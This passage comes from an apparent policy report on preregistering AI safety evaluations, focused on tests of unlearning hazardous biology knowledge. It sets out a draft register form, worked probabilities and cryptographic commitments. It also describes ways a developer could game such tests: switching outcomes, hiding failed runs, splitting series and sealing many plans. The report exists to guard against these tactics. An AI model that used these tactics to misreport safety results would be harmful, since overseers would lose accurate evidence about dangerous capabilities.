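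Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol on very short timelines, and doubt that it covers everything a large company must do for its most advanced models. This is a problem because those companies make some of the most important safety claims and work on short timelines. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe company teams testing for dangerous capabilities under intense time pressure and aggressive commercial schedules.

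### Proving that the plan came first

A few recent studies use stronger ways to show that a plan preceded the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on feedback. The researchers tested 14 existing models on two tasks, using 11 configurations for each. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, scoring rules and thresholds, then waited for companies to release new models. They used the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test and treated the next five as exploratory.

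If outside researchers register a study before a model is released, they can't have already run it on that model. Registering before release offers less assurance when the developer runs the tests, because developers have their models long before the public does. A developer could get a similar benefit by registering its unlearning tests before it finishes training the base model, but outsiders would have to trust its account of when training ended.

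A cryptographic timestamp can make a plan's date hard to fake. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the researchers computed a hash of each plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They anchored the hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that is very hard to rewrite. This proves that each plan existed by a certain time. For three steps of the study, however, the timestamp came between 5 and 22 minutes after the first results, and the researchers say their own logs are the only evidence that the plan came first.

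Their candour reveals a gap in the method. A timestamp proves when the plan existed but not when the first test ran, so even the steps with an early timestamp depend partly on the researchers' logs. A small unlearning run can finish within a delay of 22 minutes.

Preregistering a plan offers less protection if researchers can change the code afterward. Before its first run, *EnvOS* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, froze its tasks, budgets, stopping rules and statistical analysis, and recorded hashes of the files involved. The software that launches the tests will not start if any of those files has changed.

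They also decided in advance which failed runs they could replace. If the model's provider rejected a request, they could rerun the test, up to a fixed number of times. If the agent used up its allotted actions without finishing, the run counted as a failure. Without such a rule, a team could dismiss an unwelcome result as a technical fault and try again.

Blinding can also protect an analysis plan that is registered after a study starts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps beginners with laboratory work. Participants attempted five tasks that together model a reverse genetics workflow, using either language models or only the internet. The researchers registered the trial before the participants began. They registered the statistical analysis plan after the study had started but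 before unblinding, as the researchers behind the PATHWAY-2 blood-pressure trial did.

The trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, which also protects against selective reporting because few teams could quietly repeat that much work until they got a result they liked. Unlearning tests are normally neither blinded nor this hard to repeat. A developer could add similar blinding by having someone else run the tests and withhold the scores until the analysis plan is registered.

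Even a strict plan can change many times. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation choices affect model rankings, logged 147 amendments and four launches halted because of defects. The team says it kept every negative result and disclosed each amendment that affected a hypothesis at the point where it mattered. This is more openness than most published trials offer, but someone still has to work out which of the 147 amendments could have altered the conclusions.

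### What reporting standards ask for

Several standards for reporting AI evaluations mention preregistration, usually as one item among many. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what companies should disclose when they test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. One checklist item covers whether the report gives "falsification" conditions, meaning results that would show its conclusions to be wrong, and whether the company registered them in advance. A company that says its model can't help someone grow a pathogen might name the score that would lead it to drop that claim.

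This item covers the case where Larch moved its threshold, because Larch would have to say whether it had set the threshold before seeing the score. But the item is only half of one of the standard's 28 criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) grades published reports on each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A company that registers nothing could therefore lose credit on this item and still do well overall.

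The checklist covers which model versions the company tested and how many times it ran each evaluation. It doesn't cover other tests or versions the company tried and left out. McCaslin and colleagues cite the private variants on Chatbot Arena as an example of this kind of selection and warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines advice from 52 papers on AI evaluation into a single reporting framework, which includes "development and design preregistration". Ghosh and colleagues also built a platform that gathers published results automatically, but it leaves out commitments made before a run. They excluded these because evaluators would have to enter them by hand, and they say earlier reporting tools were not widely adopted partly because they required that kind of work. They leave recording these commitments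 to separate preregistration systems.

That choice allowed them to cover more than 5,800 models and 635 benchmarks, far more than any voluntary register of AI evaluations is likely to attract. But a platform built from published results can't include those that companies chose not to publish. Readers can also rarely check one report against another, because 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark on the platform had a result from only one organisation.

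Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a proposal for red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers. She wants developers to register the categories of harm, the rate of harm they aim to detect, the way they choose prompts, and the criteria for their decision. The detectable rate matters because a clean result may mean very little. If a model answers harmfully to a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that a test of $n$ independent prompts finds nothing is

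$$(1-p)^n$$

AdvBench, a popular test set, has 520 prompts. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of that size. It takes about 3,000 prompts to get that chance below 5 per cent. A developer who preregisters a plan to detect a rate of one in 1,000 can see before starting that 520 prompts are too few. Without that commitment, the developer can run the 520 prompts, find no harmful answers and then decide that only a rate of one in 100 mattered.

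Kaur asks for registration before the decision to release a model, so a developer could finish the tests first and still meet the deadline. Her reporting template also has no entry for the number of model versions tested. A model that answers harmfully once in 100 prompts has about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the 520-prompt test cleanly. If Larch tested twenty such versions and the results were independent, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one passed cleanly.

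Vaccaro's template comes closest to counting attempts. It includes questions about how many versions of the prompt researchers explored, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. She doesn't treat trying many versions as misconduct, because prompts have to be developed, but readers need to know if the registered prompt was, for example, the best of fifteen. The count is self-reported, so a team could still leave out prompts it wanted to hide.

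### A registered study of safety scores

Gringras's study shows how preregistration worked in practice, including where it went wrong. He tested whether a model's safety scores change when developers put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, check its work or divide a task into parts. He registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical model on OSF before collecting data. The analysis in the study's 1 October 2026 version covers 60,112 scored answers from six models.

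He compared three scaffolds with direct questioning. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits up the question, answers the parts separately and combines the results. The safety tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refuses the right requests.

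Gringras also registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. With 60,000 answers, even a trivial difference can count as significant in an ordinary significance test, which tests for any difference at all. An equivalence test is used to check whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The scaffold passed if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for its effect lay between −2 and +2 points.

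| Scaffold | Change in average safety score | Confidence interval | Equivalent to direct questioning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 points | −1.19 to −0.30 (90%) | Yes |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 points | −1.37 to −0.28 (90%) | Yes |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 (95%) | No |

Two of these verdicts depended on the 2-point margin. With a margin of 1 point, ReAct and multi-agent would have failed the equivalence test. Both effects were small but statistically significant, so an author who wanted an alarming headline could have reported that all three scaffolds made models less safe. The choice of 2 points is still a matter of judgement, but Gringras can show that he made it before he saw the data.

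He also reported predictions that failed. The data supported only one of four registered predictions about particular safety tests, that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy. The predicted improvement in bias did not appear consistently across the scaffolds, and excessive refusals did not rise significantly. Truthfulness, which he had expected to stay the same, fell by 19 points under map-reduce.

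The study's log lists nine deviations from the registered plan. Four entries say that the problem was resolved and that the final procedure matched the plan. The other five record real changes:

- He replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler one.
- He added a sixth AI model.
- A configuration error cut the maximum length of the scaffolded answers to half the registered limit.
- He ran 402 combinations of analysis choices in place of the planned 1,000 to 2,000.
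- He based the main analysis on short prompts only, a choice the plan had left open.

The most important change was to the sycophancy test, because the questions Gringras had registered for it turned out to measure factual knowledge about AI. He replaced them through an addendum after early data collection had used the original set, and kept the old questions as a comparison. The correction was sensible, but the one prediction that succeeded depends on the replacement test, so it deserves less weight than a success on the original plan would. Readers can take this into account only because Gringras disclosed the change.

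The evidence for the large map-reduce effect is stronger. The effect was 5.6 points when he left out Claude Opus 4.6, which had also helped build the testing software, and 7.4 points when he left out GPT-5.2. The small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant in either check.

A further experiment suggests why map-reduce did so badly. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options from the parts. Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between the two forms, though some of the gap may come from his scoring them differently. He had fixed the design beforehand but not registered it, and he labels the experiment exploratory. He also found that scoring refusals by keywords, rather than with an AI judge, would have created,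 reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. If a plan names a test but not its format and scoring method, researchers can still affect the result a great deal by how they choose them.

### Objections from AI researchers

Some AI researchers doubt that registration is worth the effort. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online forum post, proposes a database of planned experiments linked to a journal that would publish the results whatever they were. The database could help researchers avoid repeating one another's failures, and automated systems might one day learn from thousands of negative results that no human has time to read. The author ultimately advises against the idea because of its many drawbacks.

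One drawback is that someone would have to review the quality of the entries, because a failed experiment is weak evidence about a method if the team was incompetent. The people best able to do this have better uses for their time. This objection is strong if the purpose is to learn which methods work, but weaker if it is to prevent selective reporting, because even a badly run attempt is another chance to get a lucky pass.

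Dangerous information is a harder problem. An entry could draw attention to hazardous research, but omitting it could leave a visible gap that outsiders could use to work out where to look. A team that registered an experiment and then published nothing might reveal that it had found something dangerous. The author suspects that the argument about gaps is too broad, since it would count against any clear map of a research field. But the concern about withheld results applies directly to work on removing knowledge of pathogens.

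The author also worries about cost and whether researchers would participate, since writing up failures takes time and gains them little if they must publish somewhere their colleagues don't respect. The author suggests cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers. These would probably get more academic failures published, but they would do little about a company that benefits from keeping its failures private.

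Gundersen, a computer scientist, wrote a magazine column about bringing Registered Reports from psychology to AI. He checked the 20 top-ranked AI journals and found that none offered the format, although 18 encouraged authors to share code and data. The column is undated, but its newest reference is from 2019, so the count may be out of date. Gundersen noted that AI researchers had hardly discussed adopting the format, so he raised most of the objections himself.

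He rejected the claim that AI research is too theoretical to need registration, citing his own survey in which 81 per cent of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. He also disputed that the field is already rigorous enough, pointing to failed attempts to reproduce results on recommender systems and other topics. He gave more weight to the objection that registration would slow publication. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with a single deadline, and reviewing the plan first would delay a new idea that a competitor might publish in the meantime. Exploratory work would gain nothing because it has no hypothesis to test yet. He concluded that journals should offer the format for experiments meant to confirm a claim, but he did not recommend it to conferences.

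Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams call a preregistration mandate a viable way to make AI research more reliable, though they acknowledge that conferences, journals and reviewers would have to agree to it. Medical journals could impose such a mandate because drug companies needed the journals. An AI developer can announce a successful unlearning attempt in its own model report on the day of release, so a journal's mandate, or its promise to publish failures, gives the developer much less reason to register.

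## What a register of unlearning attempts would record

Researchers have already drafted registration forms for work similar to unlearning. *Preregistering NLP research*, by van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), has separate questions for different kinds of study in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, by Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), offers the closest template, a two-part form for researchers who train models to predict outcomes.

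Before training anything, researchers complete part A, which covers the question, the data, the measure of success and the models they will compare. They complete part B after tuning but before the held-out test, recording the final model, any earlier use of the test data and any changes to the plan. This order suits unlearning because a developer can't name the final version before trying several.

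### One entry from start to finish

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, plans 40 runs to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model and files the entry below before the first run. The numbers are invented, except for the range of settings, which Dorna and colleagues used on a small model.

| Field | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Larch-2, version of 1 March, with a hash of its parameter file; no training to refuse questions |
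| Knowledge targeted | How to grow and modify a listed group of pathogens; forget set of 8,000 documents |
| Method and settings | GradDiff, with five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and a retain weight λ of 1, 2, 5 or 10 |
| Number of runs | 40 (each of the 20 combinations with two seeds), one checkpoint per run |
| Rule for choosing the final version | Discard versions that lose too much ability; from the rest, take the one whose accuracy on 400 development questions is closest to 25% |
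| Primary outcome and threshold | Accuracy on 1,000 held-out four-option questions after relearning, scored by letter; success if no more than 5 points above the comparison model |
| Relearning budget | One pass through 100 retain-set documents at a learning rate of 0.00002 |
| Comparison model | A smaller model trained without the forget set, with the same relearning; base model's score also reported |
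| Loss of other abilities allowed | 2 points on general knowledge, 5 points on ordinary biology |
| Reporting date | 60 days after the last run, or the day of any public claim if that comes first |

The base model's refusal training matters because a model that refuses dangerous questions may still know the answers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Meta study in which models tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. If Larch started from such a model, nobody could tell how much of a low score came from unlearning.

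Larch also fixes the number of checkpoints per run. With five, it could choose from 200 versions and still truthfully report 40 runs.

Larch can't know in advance which settings will work best, but it can say how it will choose them. It aims for a score of 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give, rather than the lowest score, because a model that almost never picks the right answer probably still contains the information needed to identify it. If every version loses too much ability, Larch reports that the series failed and doesn't use the held-out questions.

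The primary outcome includes the scoring method because a different method can change whether the attempt counts as a success. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats side by side, so Larch would list written answers as a secondary outcome. Only the primary outcome determines whether the attempt succeeded.

Feng and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may put into the model. Larch's relearning budget is a rough version of this. Dorna and colleagues trained their models on the whole forget set, which teaches the answers directly, and corrected for this by giving retain models the same training. They calculated

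$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{change in the retain model's score}}{\text{change in the unlearned model's score}}\right)$$

A value near 1 means the unlearned model regained the knowledge no faster than a model that had never learned it. Larch uses a difference in points instead because the ratio becomes erratic when both changes are small.

The comparison model is the hardest field to fill. A developer with a full-size retain model could release it instead of using unlearning, so Larch uses a smaller model of the same design. A smaller model probably learns more slowly from the same documents, which would make Larch's unlearned model look worse than it is. Larch accepts this error because it works against its claim.

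The register would include the base model's score so that readers can see how much unlearning changed it. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report dangerous capabilities both with and without safeguards, since either result alone can mislead. A score of 30 per cent after unlearning would show little effect if the base model had scored 32.

The limits on lost ability are Larch's own choice. Dorna and colleagues excluded models as unusable in practice if they had lost more than 20 per cent of their general ability, but a company would probably want a much tighter limit for a product.

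### An amendment and an outcome switch

Larch files part A on 3 March. A week later, after 14 runs, a biologist on the team notices that 40 of the held-out questions also appear among the development questions. Larch files an amendment that removes the 40 questions, leaves the threshold unchanged, and gives the reason, the date and the number of runs completed. The register keeps the original entry beside the amendment.

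This amendment is legitimate because the duplicates were a fault regardless of the scores, and no model had yet answered the held-out questions. If anything, the change makes success harder, because Larch chooses its final version by score on the development questions.

A register should make such corrections easy. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their form. One had registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the mean and decided during training that the most common value would be better, but kept the mean because of the plan. Part B of the form allows changes as long as researchers declare them, so the student could have switched.

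On 24 March, with all 40 runs complete, Larch files part B, identifying the chosen version by its hash and stating that it has not used the held-out questions. It then runs the test. The chosen version answers 28 per cent of the questions correctly before relearning and 43 per cent afterwards. The comparison model scores 29 per cent after the same relearning, so the gap is 14 points and the attempt has failed. The standard error of the gap is about 2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the failure.

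An honest report would state that the attempt failed on its primary outcome, and could still give the 28 per cent as a secondary result. Larch instead announces that accuracy on hazardous biology "fell from 64 to 28 per cent, close to guessing" and leaves out the relearning test. Every number is correct, but anyone who reads the register entry can see that Larch has switched the outcome.

Larch might also try to present the switch as an amendment. On 27 March it changes the primary outcome to accuracy before relearning, arguing that relearning can teach a model the answers. The argument has some merit, as Feng and colleagues showed. But Larch knew about the problem on 3 March, chose a comparison model to deal with it, and raised the objection only after failing the test.

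### One entry per series

A drug trial has a clear deadline for registration, which is when the first participant is assigned to treatment. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) find no such clear line in NLP. Unlearning does have one, when a developer first changes a copy of the base model to remove the knowledge. It is less clear how many runs one entry should cover.

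If every run needed its own entry, the register would soon have so many entries that few readers would find the failures recorded in it. Scholten and colleagues ran seven methods 500 times each on two models, so their paper alone would have needed 7,000 entries. About 70 such papers would need as many entries as ClinicalTrials.gov gathered in its first 24 years.

Registering only the final test, as the protocol by Carro and colleagues would allow, would keep the register small but hide the failures.

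A compromise is to register each planned series of runs as one entry, log the number of runs automatically, and register the final held-out test as a separate entry. Larch's 40 runs would need two entries and a log.

The training software should count the runs. Each time a run starts, the software would record the time, the settings and the hash of the starting model, and send the register an updated total. If it counted only completed runs, a developer could stop a run that was going badly and leave it out. Runs that crash would count too, with a note of the cause. One of Hofman and colleagues' students proposed a similar time-stamped log of each step in preparing the data and training the model.

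Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could save each part of the form in the repository that holds their code. This would take almost no effort, but the developer controls the repository and may be able to alter its history, so a copy has to go to someone else on the same day.

The final test needs its own entry because it should happen only once. Machine-learning competitions enforce this by keeping the answers to the test questions secret, so competitors can only submit predictions for scoring. An outside body could similarly hold Larch's 1,000 questions until Larch files part B, so that the model is tested on questions its developer has never seen.

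A developer could still obscure how many runs it made by splitting them into several series. If Larch split its 40 runs into ten series of four, it could publicise the one that succeeded, and that entry would show only four runs. The register should therefore link all of a developer's entries that target the same knowledge and display the total number of runs. Larch would have to amend its entry to add a forty-first run. After a failed final test, it could begin another series, but it would need new held-out questions and would have to name the failed series in the new entry.

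### Do the rejected versions matter?

The main objection to such a register is that unlearning attempts differ from drug trials. Several trials of paroxetine tested the same drug, so each failure was evidence about the pill patients were taking. Larch's 40 runs produce 40 different models, and Larch will release only one. If that model passes a fresh test, it is hard to see why the other 39 matter.

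To see what the failures can add, suppose a new method has a 10 per cent chance of working. A model treated with it passes the test 90 per cent of the time if the method works and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A sizeable false-pass rate is realistic, because none of the twelve measures that Dorna and colleagues tried perfectly separated models with the knowledge from models without it.

If a developer registers a single attempt and it passes, the chance that the method works becomes

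$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.09}{0.27} \approx 33\%$$

Now suppose the developer makes ten attempts and will announce any pass. Readers who see the announcement learn only that at least one of the ten passed. This is almost certain if the method works, but it also has a probability of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent, if the method is useless. The chance that the method works is then

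$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.89} \approx 11\%$$

The announcement has told readers almost nothing. With a complete report, they can use the number of passes:

| What readers know | Chance that the method works |
|---|---|
| No results yet | 10% |
| One registered attempt, which passed | 33% |
| At least one of ten attempts passed | 11% |
| Exactly one of ten passed | about 4 in a billion |
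| Exactly six of ten passed | 18% |
| Exactly seven of ten passed | 89% |

The figure of "4 in a billion" should not be taken literally, because it is so small only if a working method passes about 90 per cent of the time, as the calculation assumes, which makes nine failures in ten almost impossible. If a working method passed only half the time, one pass in ten would leave a 0.4 per cent chance that it worked. That is still far below the 33 per cent that readers would infer if they thought the pass was the only attempt.

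The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the method works in all ten or in none, so any difference in their results is due to chance. This is a reasonable approximation when Larch repeats the same settings with new seeds. But if the attempts tend to pass or fail together because they share a base model and a set of questions, ten attempts provide less information than the table suggests.

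The assumption fails more seriously when Larch tries different settings. In one of Chew and colleagues' experiments, only the highest of four learning rates made the model forget, so the three failures were very little evidence about the fourth model.

At the opposite extreme, each version has an independent 10 per cent chance of having lost the knowledge. A version that passes then has a 33 per cent chance of being a real success, whether the other nine passed or failed. The objection is right in this case, because a fresh test is much more informative than a list of failures. A second pass raises the chance to 69 per cent and a third to 91 per cent, provided that a false pass on one test doesn't make a false pass on the next more likely.

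Testing with fresh questions corrects for a lucky score, but not for a fault in the model that the test can't detect. A version that still has the knowledge but doesn't show it on multiple-choice questions will also pass a new set of multiple-choice questions, so the second pass adds no evidence that the knowledge is gone. The full record of attempts can help show whether luck explains the passes. If 8 of 40 versions pass, that is what a 20 per cent false-pass rate would produce if none of them had lost the knowledge. If 30 pass, luck is not a believable explanation.

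Søgaard and colleagues argue that negative claims need more evidence than positive ones. One setting where a technique helps is enough to show that it can help, but showing that it doesn't help requires trying every setting. Although this seems to favour the objection, since Larch needs only one successful version, saying that a model no longer holds some knowledge is itself a negative claim. It means that no prompt and no small amount of further training will bring the knowledge back, and a single test covers only a few of those possibilities.

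The objection also depends on having fresh tests. Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to be most useful where new data are hard to get, because a constant supply of new data eventually exposes a model that was fitted to its test. Questions about hazardous biology are scarce because experts have to write them, and each question stops being a fresh test once developers have tuned on it.

Even researchers who know the rules can be tempted to reuse test data. Hofman and colleagues asked their six students what they would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three described going back to the test data, although they had just filled in a form designed to prevent that. Six students are too few to show how common this is, but they were trained researchers with nothing to gain from a good score.

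The objection is a good reason to put most weight on the final test, but the developer still needs to register that test to show that it was run only once. The record of the whole series matters most when a developer claims that its method works, or when the attempts are nearly identical. The earlier failures add little evidence about one released model that was chosen from attempts with widely different settings and then tested in several new ways.

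### Cost and delay

The form takes little time to complete. Hofman and colleagues' students completed both parts, trained a model and gave an interview in 90 minutes, although the problem was simple and some answers were supplied. Several still named time and effort as obstacles. Larch's entry might take a day or two to write. If each run took 200 minutes, as it did for Scholten and colleagues' largest model, 40 runs would occupy a high-end processor for five and a half days.

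Registering a very small experiment could take longer than running it. Dorna and colleagues report that experiments on their smallest model take 15 minutes. Registering a whole series in one entry reduces this burden but doesn't remove it.

The larger cost is the evaluation Larch commits to, because biologists have to write 1,000 questions and someone has to train the comparison model. But Larch would need good evidence for its claim even without a register. Registration only makes it harder to drop the expensive parts quietly. A small developer that can't afford a comparison model could write "none" in that field, and readers could treat its result with more caution.

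How long registration delays an attempt depends mainly on whether anyone has to approve the entry. Van Miltenburg and colleagues favour Registered Reports, a format some psychologists use, partly to slow NLP down. Much of Søgaard and colleagues' paper is a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One complains that early review would save computing but not working hours. The other replies that commenting on an early draft takes much less time than writing a full paper, and that reviewers who already know the plan will read the final paper faster.

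A register can avoid the queue by dating each entry without reviewing it, as Hofman and colleagues propose. Larch could then start its first run within minutes of filing, but nobody would check whether the plan is any good.

Another way to save effort is to require entries only where a false claim would do serious harm. Søgaard and colleagues recommend this for NLP. They consider preregistration less urgent where other researchers can easily repeat the work and mistakes are easy to correct. Removing hazardous biology knowledge from a company's model meets neither condition. Outsiders can't repeat Larch's runs without its model and forget set, and a mistaken claim could lead to the release of a dangerous model. A voluntary entry would be enough for an academic who makes a small open model forget invented authors, because that work poses no such risk.

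### Exploratory work

Much unlearning research has no claim to test yet. An engineer may want to see what happens when a method changes only the middle layers of a model, and can't name a sensible threshold in advance. One of Hofman and colleagues' students feared that preregistration would limit creativity. Søgaard and colleagues worry that if registered work looks more trustworthy and is easier to publish, supervisors may steer students towards safe questions with predictable answers.

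A short entry labeled "exploratory" would meet most of this concern. It would name the base model and the target and leave the threshold blank, and the software would count the runs. The engineer could change anything at any time, but the developer could not use the results as evidence of removal. If one version looked promising, the developer would register a confirmatory series with new questions and a link to the exploratory runs.

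The link matters because researchers can explore first and register afterwards. In Søgaard and colleagues' example, the physician Hippocrates has two ideas about the heart and the brain. He examines a group of wounded soldiers, sees which idea fits, and preregisters only that one. His later report would look like a successful prediction. Readers could use linked entries and a running count to see how much work came before the prediction.

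Søgaard and colleagues also want researchers to be free to reclassify a registered study as exploratory. They compare two researchers who expect the same technique to perform best. Ann finds that a rival technique does better and reports that. Bob keeps looking for datasets until his favourite comes out ahead. Both depart from their plans, but Ann's departure is much more useful to everyone else, so Søgaard and colleagues argue that a register should leave room for it.

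This freedom needs a limit when a developer has a product to release. Larch could fail its final test in March, relabel the series as exploratory and say no more about it. A suitable rule, suggested by a reviewer of Søgaard and colleagues' paper, is that researchers must report the results of the registered study before testing something else. Larch could then still relabel the series, but the failed test would remain on the record.

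Another objection is that preregistration could backfire, because people who have publicly predicted success may interpret their results more generously to avoid embarrassment. Søgaard and colleagues raise this possibility, and it is plausible. An unlearning entry can reduce the problem by leaving out predictions. Larch has to say what would count as success, but not whether it expects to succeed.

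### Vague and excessive entries

Hofman and colleagues' students show how easily a plan becomes vague. Several treated part A as a list of options and had to be reminded to choose. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem. Others named a standard measure but forgot to say whether they would calculate it for each category or average it over all categories. The students had an interviewer to point out these problems, but a company filling in an online form would not.

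The website could catch some vague entries by requiring a numerical threshold and a relearning budget, but it would be harder to check automatically whether "knowledge of pathogens" is precise enough. As a practical standard, two outsiders given the model, the questions and the entry should be able to work out the primary outcome separately and reach the same verdict. An auditor could check this on a random sample of entries. Hofman and colleagues report from their own experience that people learn with practice what to specify and in how much detail.

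A developer can also register too many primary outcomes. If Larch named twelve, each with a 20 per cent chance of a false pass, a useless method would have about a 93 per cent chance of passing at least one, assuming the outcomes were independent. The remedy is to allow only one primary outcome per series and treat everything else as secondary. A developer that needs two could require the model to pass both.

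Frequent amendments have a similar effect, since a plan that changes every week commits the developer to little. Søgaard and colleagues' sceptical philosopher makes this point about both surplus hypotheses and constant updates. A fixed limit on amendments would be too crude, because some series run into many genuine problems. It would be better to show the number of amendments at the top of the entry and mark those the developer filed after seeing any scores.

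The form can also grow. The same philosopher compares preregistration to conference submission forms, which start short and gain requirements over time. A register of unlearning attempts would be under the same pressure, because every new way of hiding a failure would be a reason to add another question. Keeping the ten fields fixed and putting further details in an attached plan would keep the form short for developers and let readers know where to find the threshold.

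## Confidential entries and unregistered attempts

Larch's register entry would reveal more than a company normally tells its competitors, including the name of an unreleased base model and the method and settings. It would also list the pathogens that worry Larch most, and the 8,000 documents in the forget set would help anyone who wanted to grow them. Reporting a failure could be even more dangerous, because if Larch states that the knowledge came back after one pass through 100 ordinary documents, anyone able to retrain the model will know how to try to recover it.

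A register also has little value if developers can avoid it. Larch could make its 40 runs first and register only the best one, or register nothing. Confidentiality makes this harder to catch, because outsiders aren't allowed to see the entries, so they can't tell whether any are missing.

### Who gets to see an entry

A register could publish entries immediately, publish them after a delay, or leave them with a regulator or auditor. It could also publish only a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a plan that stays sealed.

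| Arrangement | What the public sees at the start | Who can judge the plan before the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public entry | Everything | Anyone | Reveals methods and hazardous details |
| Entry held by a regulator or auditor | Nothing, or a count | The regulator or auditor | The public may never hear of failures |
| Delayed publication | A short record | Whoever approves the delay | Details of a failure may stay hidden while people use the model |
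| Fingerprint of a sealed plan | A code and a date | Nobody | The developer can seal several plans |

A fully public entry suits academic work on harmless material, but a company removing hazardous knowledge has a good argument for withholding part of its entry.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for confidential access on the grounds that many safety details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret. They add that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict terms. An auditor might read Larch's plan on Larch's premises under a nondisclosure agreement and publish only a conclusion.

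Antidepressant trials show the risk of a confidential register, because the FDA knew about failed trials that most doctors had never heard of. Freedom-of-information requests eventually made some of its files public, but Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts unredacted AI audit reports and auditors' working papers from such requests once they reach state officials. A confidential register should therefore at least publish how many series each developer has entered and how many failed.

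The sponsor of a British drug trial can ask to postpone full registration to protect a commercial secret, but must still publish a minimal record immediately. The Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethical review of health research, explains these rules in *Registering research studies*. The minimal record names the sponsor and the lead researcher, and gives the ethics committee's decision, the main dates and the reason for the delay. It describes the trial only in a phrase such as "bioequivalence in 24 healthy volunteers".

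The delay lasts up to 30 months from the end of the trial. A sponsor can extend it to up to ten years, though normally only for the results, not the registration. The HRA grants a permanent waiver only in exceptional cases, such as national security, and never to protect a commercial secret. Phase 1 trials that involve only healthy volunteers get the delay automatically. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* explains that companies want to be confident their commercial interests are safe before they bring such a trial to Britain.

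In its minimal record, Larch might give its name, the dates, the reason for the delay and a description such as "40 runs to remove hazardous biology knowledge from one model". Outsiders would then know that a result was due. A thirty-month delay is too long because Larch might have released and replaced the model by then. The delay should end on the day Larch makes any public claim about the removal.

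How long a field should stay confidential also depends on what it contains. Competitors lose interest in old learning rates, but a list of dangerous pathogens stays dangerous and should never be published. An auditor could keep that list, the documents and the test questions permanently confidential. The number of runs, the type of test, the threshold and the result are much less sensitive, and readers need them to detect selective reporting. An attacker could learn from a failed result that the knowledge is still in the model, but could often discover this anyway by testing the released model.

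### A fingerprint, step by step

A fingerprint lets Larch date its whole plan in public without showing any of it:

1. Larch saves the plan as a file $P$ and generates a long random number $r$.
2. It joins the two and feeds them into a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a code of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint $h = H(r \,\|\, P)$ has 64 characters, however long the plan is.
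3. The register publishes $h$ with Larch's name and the date. Larch keeps $r$ and $P$ secret.
4. After the runs, Larch gives $r$ and $P$ to an auditor or publishes them. Anyone who has them can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published code.

The random number prevents outsiders from working out an entry by guessing. Much of an entry is a form with a limited number of likely answers. If an outsider could narrow Larch's plan down to a million possibilities, an ordinary computer could calculate all their fingerprints within seconds and find the one that matched. A 256-bit random number has too many possible values for this to work.

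A match shows that the plan existed when the register published the code, because nobody knows a practical way to write a different plan afterwards that produces the same code. If Larch intended fraud from the outset, it could search for two plans with the same code, but that would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

But a match doesn't prove that Larch sealed only one plan. Suppose that on 3 March Larch seals 60 plans, one for each combination of twelve tests and five thresholds, and after the runs it opens one that its results happen to satisfy. The date is genuine and the code matches, but the other 59 codes look like random characters, so nobody can tell which plans they represent.

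A developer could register cryptographic fingerprints of many confidential plans and later reveal only the plans that succeeded. The mathematics can't prevent this, so the register needs rules that do. It would accept fingerprints only from named developers, number each developer's fingerprints in order, display the total, and require the developer to reveal the plan behind every fingerprint by a fixed date. Sixty fingerprints for one series of attempts would then look suspicious, and any plan not revealed would count as an unreported attempt. Fingerprints posted elsewhere, such as on a blockchain, would not count as registration.

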